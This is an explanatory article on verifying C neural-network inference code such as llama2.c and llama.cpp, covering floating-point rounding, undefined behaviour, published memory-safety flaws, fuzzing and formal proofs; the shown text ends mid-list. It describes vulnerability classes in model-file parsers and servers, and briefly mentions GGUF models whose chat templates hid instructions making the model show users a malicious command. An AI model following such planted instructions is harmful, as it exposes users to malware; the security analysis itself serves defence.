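# Verifying neural-network inference code written in C: what proofs and tests can and cannot guarantee

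## What does a C inference engine compute, and what does it mean for it to be correct?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, whose values are set during training. An inference engine is a program that loads those weights and computes the network's output for a given input. Training usually takes place in large Python frameworks, but inference needs far less software, and many developers write inference engines in C. C compiles for almost any processor, needs little supporting software and gives the programmer control of memory. But it checks almost nothing while a program runs, so a program that reads past the end of an array may crash, return a wrong number or appear to work.

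Software verification means establishing that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. It matters most where a wrong number can cause physical harm. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, recall that errors in converting between number types destroyed a $370 million rocket in flight and, in a faulty air-defence missile, led to soldiers' deaths. Neither case involved a neural network, but a neural network in C is almost entirely arithmetic on arrays, so it can contain the same kinds of mistake.

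### One forward pass through llama2.c

In July 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published llama2.c, which runs Meta's Llama 2 language models from one C file, run.c. The file needs only the standard C library and a system call that maps files into memory (Inference Lineage, *Repos*). The project has more than 20,000 stars and 2,657 forks, according to its index entry in Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. Many people have copied and adapted the file. masuidrive (2023) posted an August 2023 version with Japanese comments, and imi2 posted a later version adapted to Llama 3 (*run.c*).

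A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a fragment of one. Each forward pass takes a token and its position in the text, and returns a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The program uses those scores to pick the next token, feeds it back in and repeats. One small model distributed with the project, stories15M, has internal vectors of 288 numbers, six layers, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and about 15 million weights.

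The weights file opens with a header of seven integers: the width of the internal vectors (`dim`), a second and larger width, the number of layers, two counts of attention heads, the vocabulary size and the maximum text length. The weights follow as a run of floating-point numbers with no labels or separators. The program maps the file into memory so that it can read the weights as an ordinary array, then moves a pointer along the array by `vocab_size * dim` numbers for the token table, `n_layers * dim` for the first set of normalisation weights, and so on. The position of every tensor (an array of numbers with one or more dimensions) therefore depends only on the header. The loader measures the length of the file, but neither version compares it with the length that the header implies. A negative vocabulary size means that the last layer has its own weights.

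The computation proper begins with a lookup. The program copies row number `token` of the token table into a working vector `x`, and each layer then modifies `x` in turn. A layer starts by normalising: it divides every element by the root mean square of the whole vector, with 0.00001 added under the root to avoid division by zero, and multiplies the result by a weight. Next come products of a matrix and a vector, where the program spends most of its time. The function that computes them is short. In masuidrive's copy it amounts to this:

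```c
void matmul(float *xout, const float *x, const float *w, int n, int d) {
    /* w: d rows of n weights; x: n inputs; xout: d outputs */
    for (int i = 0; i < d; ++i) {
        float val = 0;  /* running total for this row */
        for (int j = 0; j < n; ++j) {
            val = val + w[i * n + j] * x[j];
        }
        xout[i] = val;
    }
}
```

The matrix `w` has `d` rows of `n` numbers, stored end to end, so row `i` starts at index `i * n`. For each row, the inner loop multiplies the weights by the matching elements of `x` and adds the products from left to right. In stories15M, these loops perform about 15 million multiplications per token, roughly one for each weight.

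Three such products turn `x` into a query, a key and a value. The engine stores the key and value of every position in a cache, so that later tokens can refer back to them. It also rotates pairs of numbers in the query and key by an angle that depends on the position, which is how word order enters the calculation. Attention then works separately in each of several heads, which are slices of these vectors. For each earlier position, and the current one, the engine multiplies the query by the stored key element by element, sums the products and divides by the square root of the slice's length. A function named softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

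weight of position t = exp(s_t − m) / (sum over all positions u of exp(s_u − m)), where m is the largest score.

The head outputs the average of the stored values under those weights. Another matrix product mixes the heads, and the engine adds the result to `x`. The second half of the layer normalises again and uses two matrix products to expand the vector to the larger width. It passes one of the two results through a smooth non-linear function, multiplies the two element by element, shrinks the product back to the original width and adds it to `x`. After the last layer, a final normalisation and one more matrix product give the logits.

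The last step is sampling. If the temperature is zero, the program takes the token with the highest logit. Otherwise it divides the logits by the temperature, applies softmax to get probabilities, and draws a random number between 0 and 1. It then goes through the vocabulary, adding up probabilities until the total exceeds that number. If the total never exceeds it, the function returns the last token, on a line commented "in case of rounding errors". That line would never run in exact arithmetic, because the probabilities would add up to 1.

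### Numbers in 32 bits

The type `float` is, on ordinary machines, the 32-bit format of the IEEE 754 standard, known as binary32. Manino and colleagues note that it is also the default in the training frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow. One bit holds the sign, eight bits the exponent e and 23 bits the fraction f. For e between 1 and 254 the value is

± 1.f × 2^(e − 127),

which gives 24 significant binary digits and a largest value of about 3.4 × 10^38. An exponent field of 0 encodes zero and some very small numbers. A field of 255 encodes infinity if the fraction is zero, and otherwise NaN, "not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0 or infinity divided by infinity. Any arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, and any test of whether a NaN is greater than, less than or equal to something comes out false.

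Most exact results fall between two representable numbers, and the hardware stores the nearer one. The difference is the rounding error. Rounding makes addition non-associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). For example, let a = 16,777,216 (2^24) and b = c = 1. Above 2^24, binary32 can represent only even integers, so a + b is exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and the tie-breaking rule rounds it down to 16,777,216. Adding c gives 16,777,216 again. But b + c = 2, and a + 2 is exactly 16,777,218. The variable `val` in the matrix-vector loop is a running total, so its final value can also depend on the order of the additions.

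Softmax subtracts the largest score from every score so that the exponentials don't overflow to infinity. In real arithmetic the subtraction doesn't change the result, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Suppose two scores are 100 and 99, so the exact weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. Without the subtraction, exp(100) and exp(99) both exceed the largest binary32 value and become infinity, and infinity divided by infinity is NaN. With the subtraction, the program computes exp(0) and exp(−1) and gets the right weights.

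Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues use the example of SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1), which mathematically never decreases as x grows. In binary32, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, but SoftSign of 15.00000286 is about 0.93749994. The result drops because adding 1 to the larger input gives an exact sum halfway between two representable numbers. The sum rounds upward, which makes the denominator slightly too large and the quotient too small. The theorem that SoftSign never decreases is therefore false for the C function.

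### Undefined behaviour

On a system that follows IEEE 754, a floating-point overflow gives infinity and the program carries on. By contrast, the C standard sets no requirements for what happens after certain integer and pointer operations, which is called undefined behaviour. Examples include reading or writing outside an array, dividing an integer by zero, and overflow of a signed integer, meaning a result too large for its type. (Unsigned integers wrap around to zero, and C defines that.) Because the standard permits anything, a compiler may assume that undefined behaviour never occurs. It may replace the test `x + 1 > x` for a signed integer with "true", and so delete a check that the programmer wrote to catch overflow.

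The August 2023 version of run.c finds where each tensor starts by multiplying `int` values, which on most machines cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. Every product fits for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. The 13-billion-weight model has 40 layers, a width of 5,120 and a feed-forward width of 13,824, and the product of the three is 2,831,155,200. On most processors the stored result would be a large negative number, and the pointer would move backwards, out of the file. The later version first converts the number of layers to a 64-bit unsigned type, and a comment there mentions models with 13 billion or more weights.

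That repair was partial, because imi2's version still multiplies three `int` values to calculate how much memory the key cache needs. With 32 layers, 131,072 positions and keys of 1,024 numbers, which are the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B at its full text length, the product is exactly 2^32. On ordinary hardware that wraps to zero. A request for zero bytes can succeed, and the engine would then write keys into memory it never obtained, an error that can't be found from the network's mathematics alone.

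### Four things "correct" can mean

People who call an inference engine correct may mean any of four things, and each needs its own specification. Such a specification usually states that if the input lies in one set (the precondition), the output lies in another (the postcondition).

The most basic claim is that the program never breaks C's rules on memory and arithmetic. A large part of this is memory safety, which means that the program never reads or writes outside the memory it is entitled to use. The C standard largely supplies the postcondition. The precondition takes more thought, since a guarantee for every well-formed weights file is much weaker than one for every file. Settling the claim also requires reasoning about floating-point values, because they can affect which memory the program accesses. For example, if one of the final normalisation weights is NaN, every logit and every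 probability becomes NaN. Top-p sampling, one of the sampling methods in run.c, first keeps only the tokens whose probability is at least a cutoff. Comparing NaN with the cutoff always gives false, so it keeps no tokens, computes the index of the last remaining candidate as −1, and reads the memory just before the start of its array.

A stronger claim is that the program computes the specified floating-point function, bit for bit. Someone has to write down that function, and a description of the network is not enough. For the matrix-vector loop, the specification could be to start from zero and go from left to right, rounding each product and then each sum. The original run.c can split this loop across several processor threads and still meet the specification, because each thread takes whole rows. A faster version that kept eight partial sums per row would compute a different function. Manino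 and colleagues point out that ONNX, a common file format that describes a network as a graph of operators, leaves such details open. The C math library leaves another gap, because `expf` in softmax and `cosf` in the rotation may return slightly different values on different systems.

Conformity can also fail for reasons unrelated to rounding. The part of run.c that splits text into tokens has a comment from its author, "pretty sure this isn't correct in the general case". When a character is missing from the vocabulary, the Llama 3 adaptation breaks it into bytes and turns each byte into a token by adding 3. That offset comes from Llama 2, whose vocabulary begins with three special entries. Llama 3's does not, so the model receives the wrong tokens. They are all still valid indices into the token table, so no memory-safety analysis would detect the error.

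The third claim is that the computed result is close to the exact real-valued one. Its specification is a function on real numbers together with a tolerance, and proving it requires bounding the accumulated rounding error. Conformity to a floating-point specification is not enough, because a softmax that does not subtract the maximum could match its specification perfectly and still return NaN where the exact answer is 0.73. It is also hard to say in general how small the tolerance should be. If the two highest logits differ by less than the error, the engine may output a different token than exact arithmetic would, and every later token depends on that one.

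The last claim, and the one users tend to care about, is that the model's answers are good. A few narrow parts of this claim can be stated precisely. Robustness, for example, requires the network's answer to stay the same for all inputs within a given distance of one input. But nobody has a specification of "answers medical questions truthfully" that is precise enough for a proof.

The other three claims can all hold for a useless model. If a weights file has the right length and a sensible header but every weight is zero, each normalisation and matrix product returns zeros, and every logit is exactly 0, with no rounding error. At temperature zero, the program then prints token number 0 until it stops. An engine with a complete proof of memory safety, conformity and accuracy would correctly produce this output. Conversely, a good model can run for years on an engine with a memory error that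 no ordinary prompt triggers.

Conformity does depend on the first claim, though. If an execution contains undefined behaviour, it has no meaning in C, so the program has not computed a defined function.

### Tests, proofs and sound analyses

A test runs the program on particular inputs and checks the outputs. It provides no direct evidence about other inputs, and trying them all is feasible only when there are few enough. A function of one `float` has 2^32 possible inputs, which can all be tested, but a matrix-vector product on 288 floats has 2^9216, which cannot. A proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition, by reasoning about the code instead of running it. For the loop above, if `w` holds `n * d` numbers, `x` holds `n`, `xout` holds `d`, and `n * d` fits in an `int`, then `i * n + j` always lies between 0 and `n * d − 1`, for matrices of any such size. A sound analysis is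 an automatic method that never declares a property proved when it is false. Many sound analyses compute a range that is certain to contain every value a variable can take, which can cause false alarms. For example, an analysis that tracks the scores in softmax and their maximum as two separate ranges, each from −100 to 100, will compute that their difference might reach 200 and warn of an overflow in `expf`. No overflow can occur, because no score exceeds the maximum, but the two ranges don't record that relationship. When a property is false, some tools can also supply a counterexample, a concrete input on which it fails, like the pair of SoftSign values above.

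### Small engines, generated code and llama.cpp

How hard an inference engine is to verify depends a good deal on what kind of program it is. llama2.c is a small general engine. The same code runs every model in its format and reads all sizes from the model file at run time. Carlini's *chat gpt 2 in c* describes an even smaller program, which runs the older model GPT-2 from about 3,000 bytes of source, with some admitted quirks in how it handles non-English characters. Short code is easier for a person to read, but a proof about a general engine like llama2.c still has to cover every combination of sizes that a file might declare.

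Code generators instead write C code for one specific network. onnx2c does this from an ONNX file. According to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, it targets microcontrollers, fixes all buffers at compile time, avoids dynamic memory allocation and needs no library beyond the C math functions. keras2c does something similar for networks built with the Python library Keras. The company emmtrix announced a newer generator, emx-onnx-cgen, in *New Open-Source Release* (2026). It produces C whose memory layout and control flow are fixed in advance, and emmtrix presents this code as suitable for safety-critical systems.

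This is an advantage for verification. Every loop limit and array size in the generated C is a constant, so the overflows described above either happen on every run or never happen, and the program has no weights file to misread. However, someone must either prove that the generator translates every network correctly or check each program it produces, and repeat the check when the network changes.

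llama.cpp is a different sort of object from both. It is a large C and C++ project that runs many families of language models, and llama.cpp's *Inference of Meta's LLaMA model (and others) in pure C/C++* lists special code for ARM, Apple and x86 processors and for several makes of graphics card. It also supports quantisation, the storage of weights as small integers, at sizes from 8 bits down to 1.5. The ten-line loop above therefore corresponds to a whole collection of hand-tuned routines, which add in different orders and round in different places, and a proof about one of them does not carry over to the next. The project can download models from a public repository and run as a server as well, so both its weights files and its prompts may come from strangers.

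## Which memory errors occur in inference engines, and what does fuzzing find?

Most people who run a language model on their own machine download its weights from a public repository, and the uploader may be a stranger. llama.cpp reads weights from GGUF files. According to SonarSource (2025), a GGUF file starts with the letters GGUF, a version number and a 64-bit count of the tensors. Metadata, such as the vocabulary, come next, followed by a directory that gives each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and position in the file. The weights come last.

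The loader multiplies the dimensions to find how much memory to allocate, adds up positions to find where each tensor starts, and repeats its loops as often as the counts specify. If any of these numbers is wrong and the loader doesn't check it, the program may read or write the wrong memory before the user types a prompt.

*LIMA* (Sen, Longoria and Liu, 2026) covers 60 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in four programs that run language models locally: llama.cpp, vLLM, Ollama and LocalAI. It attributes 25 of them to malicious model files. Eleven of those were errors in the way llama.cpp parses GGUF. Five were heap buffer overflows, in which the program accesses memory past the end of a block it allocated while running. Three were integer overflows in size calculations, and the rest were a null pointer, an out-of-bounds array access and a use of uninitialised memory. Ollama had seven flaws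 that came from the same kinds of field in model files, but it is written in Go, which checks array bounds at run time, so bad values crashed it, whereas in llama.cpp they could corrupt memory. These figures count only flaws that people looked for and reported, so they are a poor guide to which program has the most errors.

### A matrix too large for its index

In the matrix-vector loop in llama2.c, an ordinary-looking size can cause such an error. If a model has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and internal vectors of 12,288 numbers, its last matrix has `d` = 256,000 rows of `n` = 12,288 weights. Both `d` and `n` fit easily in an `int`, but the matrix has 3,145,728,000 entries, which is above the usual `int` limit of 2,147,483,647.

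The loop calculates each weight's index, `i * n + j`, as an `int`. The first 174,762 rows are read correctly. In the next row, `i` is 174,762 and `i * n` is 2,147,475,456. When `j` reaches 8,192, the index should be 2,147,483,648, which is one more than a 32-bit `int` can hold. On ordinary hardware the sum wraps around to −2,147,483,648, and the program tries to read memory 8 GiB before the start of the matrix. But signed overflow is undefined behaviour, so a compiler may instead keep the index in a 64-bit register, and the program then gives the right answer. The same source code can therefore work at one compiler setting and crash at another. Converting `i` to a 64-bit type before multiplying fixes the bug.

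A 64-bit type can overflow too, if someone chooses the dimensions to make it overflow. MITRE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of known security flaws, describes such an overflow in `ggml_nbytes`, a C function in llama.cpp's tensor library, ggml, that calculates how many bytes a tensor occupies. Before build b7824, a file could declare dimensions for which the function returned about 4 MB when the tensor needed exabytes. Unsigned 64-bit arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 2^64, so a true size of 2^64 + 4,194,304 bytes comes out as 4,194,304. The code didn't check that each product in the calculation fit in 64 bits, so the program validated the wrong size and later accessed memory past the end of a block that was far too small.

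This type of error has recurred. Willison writes in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* that the researcher Neil Archibald reported several memory errors in the parser in January 2024, and that patches followed within six days. In July 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) recorded another integer overflow in the same parser, which again led to reads and writes outside a memory block.

### Flaws in llama.cpp's servers and library

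The GGUF parser and llama.cpp's servers are written in C++. C++ leaves memory management to the programmer much as C does, so the errors are similar, but a verifier that accepts only C can't analyse these parts. Several of the worst recent flaws are in components that many users never start.

One of these is the RPC server, an optional program that lets several machines share the work of running a model. A client sends it descriptions of tensors and commands such as "copy this tensor to that one", and the server has to check that each address lies inside a buffer it allocated. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives the official description of a flaw published on 26 November 2026 and rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The server skipped its bounds check when the destination tensor had zero elements, and so occupied no memory, but it still carried out the copy and could write outside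 the buffer. Anyone able to connect could crash the server or possibly run code on it. Faisal's *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026) reports that the flaw affects builds b11450 to b12657 and that the fix came out on 24 November. The maintainers had already called the RPC component "fragile and insecure" in their documentation and warned against running it on an open network.

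A similar exception had caused an earlier flaw in the same server. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*, the function that unpacks a tensor from a message skipped all bounds checks if the tensor's buffer field was 0. Build b8492 fixed this by rejecting that value. In August 2026, Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* noted that the function still didn't validate the operation specified in a tensor or the operation's parameters. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* describes another flaw in the function: unexpected tensor sizes trigger an assertion, a check that stops the program when it fails. The project's issue tracker automatically closed the reports of these two later flaws because nobody had responded to them. Patching one bad value at a time evidently left others open. It would be safer to define a valid tensor once and check every tensor against that definition,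 including empty ones.

A talk at the security conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026 covered ten more vulnerabilities. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) examined three places where llama.cpp's native code relies on something outside it: the metadata in GGUF files, the web server's handling of requests, and the code that connects the library to Android apps. They found integer overflows, out-of-bounds accesses and uses after free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

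The two errors with the highest scores are in llama-server, the project's C++ web server, and occur only with an option that unloads the model when idle. A worker thread checks that the model is loaded, releases its lock and starts to parse a request. If the main thread then unloads the model, the worker reads a vocabulary that no longer exists. *CVE-2026-43632* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists six kinds of request with the second of these flaws. The server needed to hold the lock until the worker had finished with the vocabulary. Sample code for Android, also in C++, had the same type of error, because one thread could free data while another was using it. The project replaced that sample in December 2025, but many apps had already copied it.

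Other flaws among the ten are in the core library. One function multiplied sizes supplied by its caller without checking for overflow. Another, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-43630*, restored a saved session from disk and could read past the end of an array if the file contained a sequence number that was too large. Tokarev and Itach found five of the ten still unpatched on 1 June 2026 and published their own patches.

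They found the use-after-free bugs by reading the code. They wrote out the steps of two threads side by side and looked for an order in which one thread frees memory that the other still uses. They then built a test to see whether that order could occur.

### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs to provoke crashes. Purely random bytes are of little use against a file parser, because it rejects nearly all of them at the first check. A coverage-guided fuzzer, such as AFL++ or libFuzzer, therefore uses information from each run to choose the next input:

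1. A programmer supplies some valid inputs, called seeds, and usually a harness, a short function that passes a block of bytes to the code under test.
2. The compiler inserts a counter at each branch of the program, so that the fuzzer can tell which parts of the code a run reached.
3. The fuzzer alters an input, for example by flipping bits, replacing a number with 0 or a very large value, or joining two inputs together.
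4. It runs the program on the result. If the run reached new code, the fuzzer keeps that input and alters it further.
5. If the run fails, the fuzzer saves the input so that the programmer can reproduce the failure.

Without added checks, a run fails only if the program crashes, hangs or uses too much memory. Many memory errors cause none of these, so programmers usually compile the program with sanitizers, which insert such checks. AddressSanitizer keeps a table, with one byte for every eight bytes of memory, that records which bytes the program may use. It puts forbidden zones around each array and marks memory as forbidden when the program frees it. Before each read or write, the inserted code looks up the address and stops the program with a report if the address is forbidden. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer adds tests to operations such as signed arithmetic, division and shifts. In the example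 above, it would report `i * n + j` as soon as it overflowed, whatever the program read next.

AddressSanitizer misses an out-of-bounds access that skips over a forbidden zone and lands in another array in use. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer normally ignores unsigned wraparound because C defines the result. A size that wraps to 4 MB therefore triggers no report when the program calculates it. The sanitizers can report the error only if the test run later reaches an access outside the block.

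A fuzzer should find the first overflow in llama2.c very quickly. The loader multiplies the vocabulary size by the vector width as `int` values when it steps past the token table, so a 28-byte file containing only a header can trigger a report. Suppose the programmer then makes the loader calculate in 64 bits and reject any file shorter than its header implies. The matrix loop can still overflow, but only on a matrix of more than 2^31 weights, which at four bytes per weight now requires a file of about 8.6 GB or more. Fuzzers would probably never trigger this overflow, because they mostly use inputs of a few kilobytes in order to run many per second.

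*Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server* (Rohlf, 2025) describes in detail how Rohlf fuzzed that server. OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, already had fuzzers for llama.cpp, but none targeted the RPC server. Rohlf's harness created two connected sockets inside one process. It wrote a valid opening message followed by the fuzzer's bytes to one socket, and ran the server's own message loop on the other. Using a single process let libFuzzer track which branches each message took.

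The server crashed almost immediately. Commands in an unexpected order made it follow null pointers. It also took a 64-bit message length straight from the network and tried to allocate that much memory. Rohlf considered these crashes unexploitable, but they ended runs before the fuzzer could reach deeper code. Rohlf therefore wrote a fix for the null pointers and suggested limiting message sizes during fuzzing. By reading the code, Rohlf also found that the server was sending its own memory addresses to clients, which can help an attacker exploit other errors. Sanitizers don't check for this kind of leak.

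### What a clean campaign shows

A fuzzing run that finds nothing is harder to interpret. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) ran AFL++ on GGUF loading for 24 hours with both sanitizers enabled, starting from valid files. More than 12 million runs produced no crashes or sanitizer reports. They also systematically changed the dimensions, offsets and allocation sizes in valid files, and the loader rejected every altered file. This is fairly good evidence that the loader they tested had few shallow errors like those Rohlf found in the RPC server, but Ibrahim and colleagues say that other vulnerabilities may exist outside the states they explored.

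If the runs were independent random draws, 12 million without a failure would put the failure rate below about one in four million, with 95% confidence. But fuzzers derive each input from earlier ones, and attackers don't choose their files at random. In the size calculation, for example, if the wrapped results were spread evenly over all 64-bit values, only about one in 4.4 trillion would be below 4 MB, and 12 million attempts would almost certainly miss such a result. Fuzzers improve these odds by trying special values such as powers of two, but a person who knows the formula can work out a suitable input directly.

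Sen and colleagues' own testing tool builds inputs from known patterns of error. For example, it sets a length field to 2^63, which turns negative if the loader converts it to a signed type. With only 33 tests across the four programs, the tool found seven previously unknown vulnerabilities. Two were in llama.cpp, but both involved unlimited recursion in the code that parses grammars, which control the output format. The tool found no new flaw in how llama.cpp handles model files, which agrees with the clean fuzzing result, but it ran only five tests on llama.cpp.

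A fuzzing campaign that finds no errors is also evidence only about the code it ran, in the version it tested. A fuzzer that only loads files never starts the RPC server, and it never has one thread unload a model while another is reading it. The zero-element flaw affects builds from b11450 onwards, and the unloading flaws arrived with a new option in December 2025, so no earlier campaign could have found either. Even a loader with no memory errors will accept a well-formed file with hostile contents. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes models whose chat template, a small program that formats each prompt, contained hidden instructions for the model to show users a malicious command.

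Sanitizers don't detect wrong numbers. If the matrix loop left out the last column, every access would stay within bounds and the program would run normally. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which more than 35% of bugs had symptoms other than a crash. The paper describes GRIEF, a fuzzer that also examines the model's output, and reports tests on vLLM and SGLang, two systems that serve many users at once. GRIEF sends overlapping requests, repeats the suspicious ones under controlled conditions and finds the first token that differs. It attributes the difference to numerical noise if the original token was almost as probable as the new one on the second run, and counts a failure if the original was much less probable.

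GRIEF found 15 potential vulnerabilities, and developers have confirmed 10 of them. In one case, a user's answer contained a value from someone else's request, although the server reported no error. But comparing two runs of the same engine can't expose a mistake that both runs make, so a test for the missing column would need a reference result from another source.

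## Can it be proved that the code never reads or writes outside its memory?

A proof can show that the matrix-vector loop in llama2.c stays inside its arrays for matrices of every size, which fuzzing cannot do. The three main methods are abstract interpretation, bounded model checking and deductive verification. They differ mostly in how much a person has to write beforehand and which matrix sizes the result covers.

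### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation tracks the set of values that each variable might take, and the simplest sets are intervals. Suppose a code generator has produced the loop for one matrix of 288 rows and 288 columns, so that `n` and `d` are both the constant 288. The analysis starts with `i` in [0, 0]. One pass through the loop adds 1, so the interval grows to [0, 1], and another pass makes it [0, 2]. To avoid 288 rounds of this, the analysis raises the upper end straight to the largest `int`. It then applies the loop's test, `i < 288`, which cuts the interval inside the loop back to [0, 287]. The same steps give [0, 287] for `j`.

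The rest is arithmetic on the ends of the intervals. The product `i * n` lies in [0, 82,656], and adding `j` gives [0, 82,943]. The matrix has 82,944 elements, numbered from 0 to 82,943, so every read of `w` is in bounds and the index never overflows. These steps don't depend on the values of the weights or inputs, so the result holds for all weights and inputs.

For the matrix with 256,000 rows of 12,288 weights, the analysis computes an upper bound of 3,145,715,712 for `i * n`. This is more than an `int` can hold, so the analysis correctly warns of an overflow.

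The analysis raises a false alarm when the sizes come from a file. Suppose the loader accepts any `n` and `d` from 1 to 1,000 and allocates exactly `n * d` numbers. The index then lies in [0, 999,999] and the array length in [1, 1,000,000]. Intervals don't record that a large index occurs only with a large array, so the analysis has to allow for index 999,999 in an array of length 1. It then warns about an error that can't occur.

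More elaborate analyses also track relationships between variables, such as `i <= d - 1`. Most handle only linear relationships, which never multiply one unknown by another. If `n` is fixed at 288, the array has `288 * d` elements and the index is `288 * i + j`, so linear relationships are enough to prove that the index stays within the array for every `d`. If `n` is also unknown, the term `i * n` is not linear, and the analysis usually raises the false alarm again. Someone then has to examine it by hand or use another method.

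### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker, such as the open-source CBMC, replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. If the limits are two rows and three columns, the matrix-vector loop becomes six copies, each with its own values of `i` and `j`. The checker then translates the copies into one logical formula that is true exactly when some copy makes an illegal access.

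The last copy has `i` = 1 and `j` = 2. It runs only if there are more than one row and more than two columns, and it goes wrong if the index is too large for the array. Its part of the formula is roughly

(d > 1) and (n > 2) and (1 · n + 2 ≥ n · d).

The tool joins the six parts with "or" and writes each integer as 32 bits. A solver then searches for values of those bits that make the formula true. Any it finds are a counterexample. Here it finds none, because n · d is at least 2n when there are at least two rows, and 2n is more than n + 2 when there are at least three columns.

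This covers only matrices of up to two rows and three columns. The tool can also check that each loop has ended after its last copy, which shows whether the limit leaves anything out. In generated code with constant sizes, that check succeeds if the limits are high enough, and the result is then a complete proof. In llama2.c the sizes come from the file, so the check fails and larger matrices remain unproved. The overflow described earlier happens only after the inner loop has run 2^31 times, which is far beyond any practical limit on the number of copies.

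Floating-point arithmetic makes the formulas much larger. To multiply two binary32 numbers, a simple circuit forms 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products and adds them. Multiplying a 288 × 288 matrix by a vector takes 82,944 multiplications, or about 48 million one-bit products. For memory safety, the tool can usually leave this arithmetic out, because no index in the loop depends on `val`.

Instead of copying the loop body, the programmer can have the solver check one arbitrary iteration, in which `i` is any number from 0 to `d - 1` and `j` is any number from 0 to `n - 1`. For the large matrix, the solver could then find `i` = 174,762 and `j` = 8,192 without running through the earlier rows. This is valid only if `i` and `j` stay in those ranges on every iteration, which must be proved separately.

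### Deductive verification

Deductive verification supplies that proof. The programmer writes a contract for each function, consisting of a precondition and a postcondition. Each loop also needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the first iteration and after every one. For C programs, many people use the open-source platform Frama-C and its specification language, ACSL. The annotations sit in special comments, which the compiler ignores:

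```c
/*@ requires 0 < n && 0 < d;
    requires n * d <= 2147483647;
    requires \valid_read(w + (0 .. n*d - 1));
    requires \valid_read(x + (0 .. n - 1));
    requires \valid(xout + (0 .. d - 1));
    requires \separated(xout + (0 .. d - 1), w + (0 .. n*d - 1));
    requires \separated(xout + (0 .. d - 1), x + (0 .. n - 1));
    assigns xout[0 .. d - 1];
*/
void matmul(float *xout, const float *x, const float *w, int n, int d) {
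    /*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= d;
        loop assigns i, xout[0 .. d - 1]; */
    for (int i = 0; i < d; ++i) {
        float val = 0;
        /*@ loop invariant 0 <= j <= n;
            loop assigns j, val; */
        for (int j = 0; j < n; ++j) {
            val = val + w[i * n + j] * x[j];
        }
        xout[i] = val;
    }
}
```

The `requires` lines are the precondition. `\valid_read` means the program may read the given range of elements, and `\valid` means it may also write them. The limit on `n * d` rules out index overflow. ACSL annotations use mathematical integers, which have no maximum, so the product can't wrap around there as it could in C. The `assigns` line specifies that the function changes only the output array.

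`\separated` means that two ranges don't overlap. This function would stay in bounds even if they did, but the program as a whole might not. In run.c, the sizes and pointers are stored in structures in memory. If an output array overlapped one of those structures, a computed float could overwrite a size, and a later loop would run past the end of its array.

Frama-C's WP plug-in turns the annotated function into proof obligations, which are logical statements that together imply the contract. An option adds the obligations that follow from C's own rules, such as one for every array access and one for every signed addition. Automatic provers then try to prove each statement. For the outer invariant, they have to show two things:

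- It holds at the start, when `i` is 0, because `d` is positive.
- If it holds at the start of an iteration and the loop test `i < d` succeeds, it still holds after `i` increases by 1.

The second of these starts from an arbitrary iteration, so the two together cover any number of iterations, by induction. The inner loop works in the same way. Inside both loops, `i` is therefore at most d − 1 and `j` at most n − 1, which gives

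i · n + j ≤ (d − 1) · n + (n − 1) = n · d − 1.

This is the last valid position in `w`, and it is below the `int` limit. The provers treat `n` and `d` as symbols rather than particular numbers, so one proof covers every pair of sizes the precondition allows.

Without the line that limits `n * d`, the provers can't prove that the index fits in an `int`, and the overflow that fuzzers would probably never trigger shows up as an unproved obligation. But an unproved obligation doesn't always mean an error. Products of unknowns are often hard for provers, which may run out of time on a true statement. The programmer may then have to add a lemma, an intermediate fact that the tool proves separately.

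A proof must also show that each caller of `matmul` passes arguments that satisfy the precondition. This depends on what that caller receives from its own callers, and so on back to the code that reads the file. A proof of the whole program would fail at run.c's loader until somebody added the missing check of the file's length.

### Why inference code suits these proofs, and where it doesn't

llama2.c allocates its working buffers once, at the start, and its forward pass runs nested counting loops over them. This avoids the hard part of a memory-safety proof for many C programs, which is tracking pointers in linked lists and trees. Those structures change shape as the program runs, and the invariants have to describe every shape they can take. In the forward pass, the loop limits come from the header and the position in the text, and hardly any branch depends on a number the network computed.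 Of the values passed to the function, only the token and its position affect which addresses it uses. Most of its contract would therefore consist of requirements that the buffers have the right sizes, the token is less than the vocabulary size and the position is less than the maximum length.

Sampling is harder because its memory accesses depend on computed numbers. Top-p sampling reads outside its array if no token reaches the cutoff, as in the earlier NaN example, so verification would require a proof that at least one token does. No such proof exists, even if every weight is an ordinary number. The cutoff is (1 − p)/(n − 1), where n is the size of the vocabulary and p is a setting chosen by the user. A model whose weights are all zero gives each of 32,000 tokens a probability of 1/32,000, or 0.00003125. If p is 0.00001, the cutoff is about 0.0000312507, so no token reaches it. With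 a more usual p of 0.9, at least one token always reaches the cutoff if the logits are finite, but proving that requires reasoning about softmax in floating point.

Several other features of real engines complicate a proof:

- **Memory mapping.** A C verifier can't look inside the system call that maps the weights file, so a person has to write a contract for it, for example that the returned block is as long as the file. On Linux, if another program shortens the file later, an access that the proof allows can still crash.
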